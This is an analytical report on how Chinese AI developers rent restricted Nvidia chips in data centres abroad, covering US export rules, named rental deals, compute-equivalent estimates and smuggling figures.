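# How much renting chips abroad offsets US export controls on Chinese AI developers

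## Chip export controls and renting computing power abroad

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power, or compute, available to Chinese companies for developing advanced AI. The controls apply to chips as goods. Until 19 November 2026 they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, Japan or even the United States and using them over a network. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are among the companies that did so.

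Renting chips abroad weakens the export controls by replacing some of the computing power that the controls stop Chinese companies from buying. The size of the effect depends on how many chips they rent. A few thousand would barely weaken the controls, while a million would weaken them substantially.

### What AI chips do

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with instructions for combining them with what the user types. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the AI chips discussed here, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

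A chip's usefulness depends on more than its arithmetic speed. Its arithmetic units sit idle unless its memory supplies them with numbers fast enough, so the memory's size and bandwidth (how much data it can deliver per second) also matter. Large models need many chips working together, and slow links between the chips can delay the whole computation.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. During training, the chips process a huge body of text or other data over weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model for users. A training run is one large job on chips that must frequently exchange data, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that an operator can spread over separate machines.

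A developer with twice as many chips can finish the same training run in roughly half the time, or attempt a larger one. It can also test more ideas before the run and serve more customers afterwards. A developer with too few chips has to do less of one of these things to do more of another.

### The controls on chips shipped to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, including Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100. Exporters could still apply for a licence, but BIS reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless it finds a strong reason to approve. This report uses "barred" as shorthand for that restriction.

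Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips, which kept them outside the rule. The controls therefore did little to hold back Chinese buyers during the single year the new chips were on sale. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that Chinese buyers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s that year.

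In October 2023 BIS revised the rule to cover these two chips as well, with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, its contemporary, but a large and fast memory. Chinese customers bought around 1.5 million of them, by ChinaTalk's count, before the Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025. Halting sales also pushed work abroad. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Chinese companies steadily increased their training in offshore data centres afterwards (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, carried by The Irish Times in November 2025).

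The US then partly relaxed its controls. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips. An exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its US shipments, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips first. The buyer must screen its own users. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want the same chips for data centres outside China.

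In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

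By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was withholding approval for large imports of H200s. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials wanted to limit dependence on American technology, particularly by having companies use Chinese processors for inference. Demand persisted, and by the end of October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

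On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, the chips came by another route, or the count is too high.

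At the end of 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully own an H200 if both governments agree, but few companies have many. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, remains off limits. Chinese companies can still freely buy weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US limits. Some of the H200 shortage is Beijing's own choice, which makes it harder to estimate how much the US controls hold back Chinese developers.

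### Measuring compute

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power when one B200 does as much arithmetic per second as fifteen H20s. To add up different chips, researchers use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. Eight bits is the length of the numbers on which the chip operates, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed advantage of shorter numbers, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones has the same TPP at either length.

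The H100's TPP works out to about 15,800, based on figures for the A100. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the A100's peak speed as 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and ChinaTalk counts an A100 as 0.315 H100e. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,980 trillion operations per second for the H100, and multiplying that by 8 gives the TPP.

Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and it equals 4,500 / 1,980, or about 2.3, H100e. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, uses 2.5. The difference probably comes from faster and slower versions of the chip, and it is small compared with the other uncertainties.

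| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 5,000 | 0.32 | Barred in October 2022 |
| H100 | 1,980 | 15,800 | 1 | Barred in October 2022 |
| H800 | 1,980 | 15,800 | 1 | Barred in October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,400 | 0.15 | Stopped in April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,980 | 15,800 | 1 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 | Barred |

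The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within these limits, while the B200 far exceeds them.

H100e measures only arithmetic, which makes it a misleading measure of the H20, rated at just 0.15 H100e. A chatbot produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. The chip does little arithmetic on each parameter, so memory often limits its speed. The H20 has high memory bandwidth and 96 gigabytes of memory, against the usual 80 for the H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. The 1.5 million H20s in China total only about 224,000 H100e, which badly understates how many users they can serve.

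Companies can also train models on the H20. Gupta and colleagues showed from published code and documentation that Tencent trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. That figure cannot refer to peak arithmetic performance, because it would imply a total processing performance (TPP) of nearly 12,000, well above the October 2023 rule's main limit of 4,800.

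Peak speed is also a figure from a specification sheet. Real workloads reach only a fraction of it, called the utilisation, which depends on software and on the links between chips. This matters most in comparisons with Chinese-made chips, whose real performance outsiders have had little chance to test. A rented Nvidia chip is more likely than a Chinese-made one to perform as its H100e figure suggests.

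### Why renting was not an export

In a cloud rental, the owner of a data centre buys and keeps the servers. The customer connects remotely, uploads data and code, and downloads the results, which may be the parameters of a newly trained model. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need a chip physically present. But in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) judges cloud access "more than sufficient" for training the most advanced models and for most commercial purposes.

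US export law lets the government control the export of an item from the United States, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. Suppose a supplier ships a server full of B200s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. That is an export to Malaysia, and until November 2026 it could in practice go ahead without a licence. A developer in Beijing then rents time on the server. Data crosses the border, but the server stays in the same building with the same owner. On the usual reading of the rules, the rental was not an export, re-export or transfer to the developer, so it didn't need a licence.

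Whether a Chinese company needed a licence to use advanced chips abroad depended on who owned them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sending an advanced chip to a company headquartered in China required a licence, wherever the chip was delivered. ByteDance therefore could not buy B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could lease a data centre from another company. The Irish Times describes this as the typical arrangement, with non-Chinese companies owning and operating the sites. "It's all legally compliant," one operator in Singapore told the Financial Times, the newspaper's source.

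The same logic applied inside the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys for a data centre in Texas never leaves the country, so its sale is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rented chips in the United States too, though there is little public information. He suggests that they preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

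BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its licences for exporting chips to foreign data centres, but under both Biden and Trump it largely did not do so. Tan suggests that BIS may have held back because Chinese customers brought revenue to American technology companies, because their use of American cloud services may have let US intelligence agencies see their work, and because the US could keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve. Before the licensing rule of November 2026, attempts to regulate remote access more broadly had failed.

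In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents that rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. But in the rule, BIS also takes positions on the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls those positions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the legality of some older arrangements, which operators and most analysts had assumed, is now open to dispute.

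## How Chinese firms rent restricted chips

At least four companies usually take part when a Chinese developer rents restricted chips abroad. A server maker builds Nvidia's chips into racks and sells them to an operator. The operator installs the racks and keeps them running, often in a building it leases from a property company. The developer, or a subsidiary it has set up in Singapore, then signs a contract with the operator to use the machines.

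The customer receives computing power rather than chips, and normally sends its training data over a network. In 2025, however, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with their data on hard drives and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold in Asia Times. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies can also install their own server cabinets in foreign data centres. Companies that installed their own restricted chips this way would have needed a US licence.

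Contracts tend to be long, and customers often pay much of the price in advance. Tan reports terms of five to seven years for Chinese customers in South-East Asia. Operators must buy the chips before earning anything from them, and a signed contract helps them borrow the money. Nscale, a British company, borrowed $105 million, or about $46,000 per chip, to finance 2,304 B200s in Norway. The loan agreement names the customer's contract, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

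The known deals take four forms, and some combine more than one:

- An operator in a third country builds a cluster for a single Chinese customer.
- The customer rents from an established cloud company with data centres abroad. This may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) or a neocloud (a smaller firm that mainly rents out AI chips).
- The customer rents through an intermediary or a foreign subsidiary.
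- The customer rents chips inside the United States.

### Clusters built for one customer

ByteDance planned a cluster of this kind in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore. In early 2026, people familiar with the plan told the Wall Street Journal that it involved about 500 Blackwell systems, or roughly 36,000 B200s, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Each system is a rack of 72 chips. Aolani would own and operate the systems, and ByteDance would use them for research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia held that ByteDance could legally use the cluster as long as it was built in compliance with US export controls.

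The hardware for the plan could cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth at the time, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia.

It is unclear how much of the Malaysian cluster Aolani has built. In September 2026 the company announced that it would install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of just over 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). Without the new chips, the total is about 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than the reported plan for ByteDance alone. Aolani may have scaled that plan down, or some of the 22,000 new chips may be part of it. The announcement also describes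 a collaboration with Nvidia that includes revenue sharing and credit support, which would help a small operator finance a cluster many times its own size.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented on a much smaller scale. According to Tan, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science.

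### Oracle, Nscale and other cloud companies

Oracle, a large American cloud provider, does business abroad with ByteDance and Tencent. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) says Oracle's relationship with ByteDance turned Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre in Johor more easily than they can identify its users. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus there holds about 584,000 H100e, more than six times as much as ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani. The estimate is based on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and company disclosures. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, so its evidence is not enough to attribute this capacity to ByteDance or Oracle. The landlord, DayOne, began as the international arm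 of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company that still owns a quarter of it, but we can't tell from this who uses the chips either.

Tencent's contract with Oracle is the largest single rental with a publicly reported number of chips. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in October 2026 that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia. The five-year lease is worth about $7 billion, and Tencent is paying some 30% of that upfront, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). Patrizio (2026) notes in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* that neither company has confirmed the deal or disclosed the type of chip, and Oracle offers both Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips.

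The price of Tencent's deal with Oracle gives some indication of which type of chip it covers. The $7 billion for 100,000 chips works out to $1.60 per chip per hour if spread over every hour of five years. That is 43% below the standard rate for an H100, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). The newer B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

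Tencent would pay $70,000 per chip over the lease. The hardware for ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of Blackwell racks would cost about the same per chip, before electricity and the building. Oracle would earn little or nothing from similar racks at that price, so the leased chips may well be H100s or H200s. But a customer that prepays billions of dollars can expect a discount, and Blackwell chips may cost less in ordinary servers than in racks. The 100,000 chips could therefore amount to anywhere from 100,000 to about 250,000 H100e.

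In an earlier, smaller deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. That is $80,000 per chip.

ByteDance's contract with the neocloud Nscale is the best documented of these deals, because Nscale filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its stock market listing. The loan agreement in those filings names the customer as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. and lists the location of the 2,304 B200s as Glomfjord, Norway. It does not mention ByteDance. That link comes from the Financial Times, which identified Spring as ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, as Dina explains. Spring brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025, but those sales came to only $33 million.

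Nscale has since agreed to much larger deals with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies, worth about $3 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (GB300 is Nvidia's name for systems built around the B300). That figure comes from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance's leases cover sites in Norway and Iceland. The deals are at different stages, so some of the capacity may not yet be in use. Nscale also discussed a lease with Alibaba, apparently without a final agreement.

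### Alibaba's chain of intermediaries

Alibaba uses chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore. Bloomberg found from documents that Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, whose Cayman Islands parent Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Operators rarely name their Chinese clients, even though the rules permitted such rentals.

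Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it grew into Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) found seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought much of the hardware. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. YTL Power denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

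*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives more detail from 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. One entry from May 2025 is an $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity over seven years. Megaspeed had to provide a $300 million bank guarantee. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, was the customer for much of the computing power. The entries add up to $13.3 billion, but that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it greatly overstates the value of the rentals.

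Some purchases match rentals closely enough to suggest that Megaspeed bought the hardware for Alibaba. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems for $804 million, plus $136 million of components. A separate $1.1 billion agreement, listed among the Apex deals, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 systems, the same as a rack of 72 GB300 chips delivers at 2.5 petaflops per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. The agreement therefore very probably covers those 249 racks, which hold 17,928 chips.

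Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex has a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". The identical number suggests these are the same machines. At eight chips per server, they contain about 18,000 H200s.

Alibaba may also have financed some of the hardware. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The entries may overlap, because they amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028. Each deposit comes to about $3.4 million per system, close to the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix paid for each GB300 rack before components. If Apex paid the deposits in full, it in effect lent Megaspeed the price of the machines, while Megaspeed remained their legal owner. If the 615 systems are also 72-chip racks, they would hold about 44,000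 chips.

Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary US licences. The records do not show hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). They show that Speedmatrix bought heavily from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. Aivres also supplies Aolani.

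On 23 November 2026 the US blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. DayOne then cut ties with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

### Renting inside the United States

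US law left Chinese companies even more freedom inside the United States. Tan notes that a sale to a foreign company's American subsidiary does not count as an export, so in principle a Chinese company's subsidiary there could have bought restricted chips. He names no Chinese company that rents chips in the country, and public evidence does not show whether such renting is large or almost non-existent.

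### The known deals side by side

The table lists the deals whose chip counts are known or can be worked out. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e.

| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | Price | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s planned | Hardware over $2.5 billion | 90,000 | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | Not known | 5,800 | Company filing; press reports for the link to ByteDance |
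| Tencent | Oracle, South-East Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | $7 billion over five years | 100,000–250,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | A Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | 38,000 | Tan |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 B300s planned | Part of about $3 billion | 15,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, South-East Asia | 17,928 B300s, inferred | $1.1 billion | 45,000 | Internal records; delivery unconfirmed |
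| Alibaba | Megaspeed, South-East Asia | 18,000 H200s, inferred | $445 million | 18,000 | Internal records; delivery unconfirmed |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | 2,300 Blackwells | Not known | 5,800 | Press reports |

Adding up the table would not give the total that Chinese companies rent, because some of the chips are only planned and ByteDance's business with Oracle is missing.

### How much each developer depends on renting

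Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, appears to depend heavily on chips abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months. Without overseas computing power, it expects to need at least twice as long, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Business Times. If computing power alone sets the pace of releases, about half or more of what Moonshot uses to develop models is abroad. This estimate is rough, because a company with less computing power can also train smaller models or run fewer experiments.

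Some of Moonshot's access may have been illegal. The Next Web reports that a senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The controls restricted possession of these chips but generally not their remote use.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, also seems to need overseas chips, though the evidence is less clear. A source told Reuters that the new US restrictions could delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until early 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had gotten better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

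ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use clusters abroad and large data-centre fleets in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that the largest hyperscaler leases about a fifth of it. That share is nearly 5 gigawatts, about fifty times the capacity in Megaspeed's agreement with YTL, although much of it serves ordinary computing rather than AI.

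These companies would keep most of their data centres if they lost access to chips abroad, but they might lose many of the chips best suited to training. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, in the article carried by The Irish Times, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia in late 2025. Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference. Tencent's executives have said that new computing power would go first to training larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to running them.

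DeepSeek was an exception. According to the same article, it was training its models inside China, on a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips it had built up before the export bans took effect. It was also working closely with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help develop Chinese AI chips. On that evidence, an end to overseas rentals would have had little direct effect on DeepSeek. But the account dates from November 2025 and relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

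Much less is known about users linked to the Chinese state. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The count does not show how many obtained access or how many chips they used. Rental contracts may not reveal state-linked use either, because a Chinese company can resell what it rents. Tencent, for example, has said its cloud business could later offer some of its new capacity to other customers.

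## How much computing power Chinese firms have at home and abroad

Chinese companies probably rented about 1 million H100e of computing power abroad in 2026, with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. They had roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China at the start of the year and perhaps twice that by the end. Cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

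Researchers have to estimate Chinese firms' total computing power from sales figures, court cases and press reports. ChinaTalk published the most complete estimate in April 2026, with separate figures for the chips that Chinese companies had imported legally, smuggled in, made at home and rented abroad.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish their sales. Using data from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The H20 accounts for nearly half of this and the H800 for another quarter. AMD contributes only about 22,000 H100e, almost all from the MI308X, its counterpart to the H20.

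Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold that chip worldwide until October 2022, so ChinaTalk had to estimate how many went to China. The China-only chips that followed are much easier to count.

Developments in 2026 could make this total badly out of date. ChinaTalk left out Nvidia's H200 because orders for it were still held up by regulators. If the stockpile in Hong Kong really holds 600,000 H200s, it equals 600,000 H100e, which is more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count, though mainland companies cannot use it yet.

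The order for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards could also add up to about 900,000 H100e, since the main US limit caps each card at a TPP of 4,800, or about 0.3 H100e. The real figure may be much lower, and the order may not be delivered in full.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of that computing power. It has made about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, each equivalent to a third of an H100, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about three quarters of one.

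Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are so weak that they total only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin together add about 96,000 H100e, and five smaller makers add 37,000 H100e.

The chip counts come largely from company reports, though some figures for smaller makers stop in June 2025. ChinaTalk is less sure how to convert the chips, especially Huawei's, into H100 equivalents, and whether the chips reach their advertised speeds.

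Forecasts for 2026 suggest that Huawei's output is hardly growing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, according to the Hudson Institute. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, at 2.5 H100e per B300. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Huawei averaged about 350,000 H100e a year in 2024 and 2025. IFP expects US production in 2026 to reach 6.89 million B300-equivalents, at least 43 times as much as Huawei's.

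Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% of the computing power of the chips that Nvidia ships worldwide, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The main constraint on Huawei's output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply an AI processor with data. Without them, Huawei cannot turn the processors it makes into finished AI chips.

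Huawei may close some of the gap in quality sooner than expected. In an analysis of H200 exports, IFP wrote that Huawei did not plan a chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei announced that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Judging by the dates, this appears to be the chip IFP had in mind. Huawei may still struggle to make it in large numbers, because launching it early does not solve the memory shortage.

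Huawei's data centres are also small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. For 2024, it relies on the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips but warned that the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

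ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100e, which is too high because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were the older, slower A100. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

For its 2025 estimate, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher chooses a plausible range for each unknown quantity, such as the number of chips in a reported smuggling scheme. A computer then picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, in this case 200,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the spread of results gives the range. The results depend on the researcher's assumptions, and repeating the calculation does not correct any that are wrong.

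ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news of a US indictment of people at Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accused them of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. The revised estimate has a range of 176,000 to 565,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two of its own estimates, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one based on chips on sale inside China.

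For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that serves Alibaba, account for nine tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI then reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China.

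Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling. It assumed that the known cases cover about a quarter of the total, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Lacking direct evidence on chips, it based this guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. Lowering the share from a quarter to a tenth raises the total from four times the known amount to ten times. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

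The second estimate starts from the number of sellers in China's grey market. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 sellers offering restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000. It allowed for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had stopped sales of the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. It also added chips smuggled in without such sellers. The resulting median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

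Epoch AI's final range is narrower than either of the two ranges behind it, partly because it is an average of them, so it probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's grey-market estimate and ChinaTalk's both borrow assumptions from CNAS, so they should agree to some extent. Their chip counts are fairly close, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. They differ more on computing power because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

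The Megaspeed case shows how easily smuggled and rented chips can be confused. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling. If they are running in another data centre outside China for Alibaba, they should be counted as rented.

Later evidence supports the higher estimates of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips.

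*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. If many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt, the total could approach 2 million H100e. This figure covers nearly a year more than Epoch AI's estimate, but it still suggests that Epoch AI's median was too low.

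Official documents show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

### The total inside China

ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise that to 2 million.

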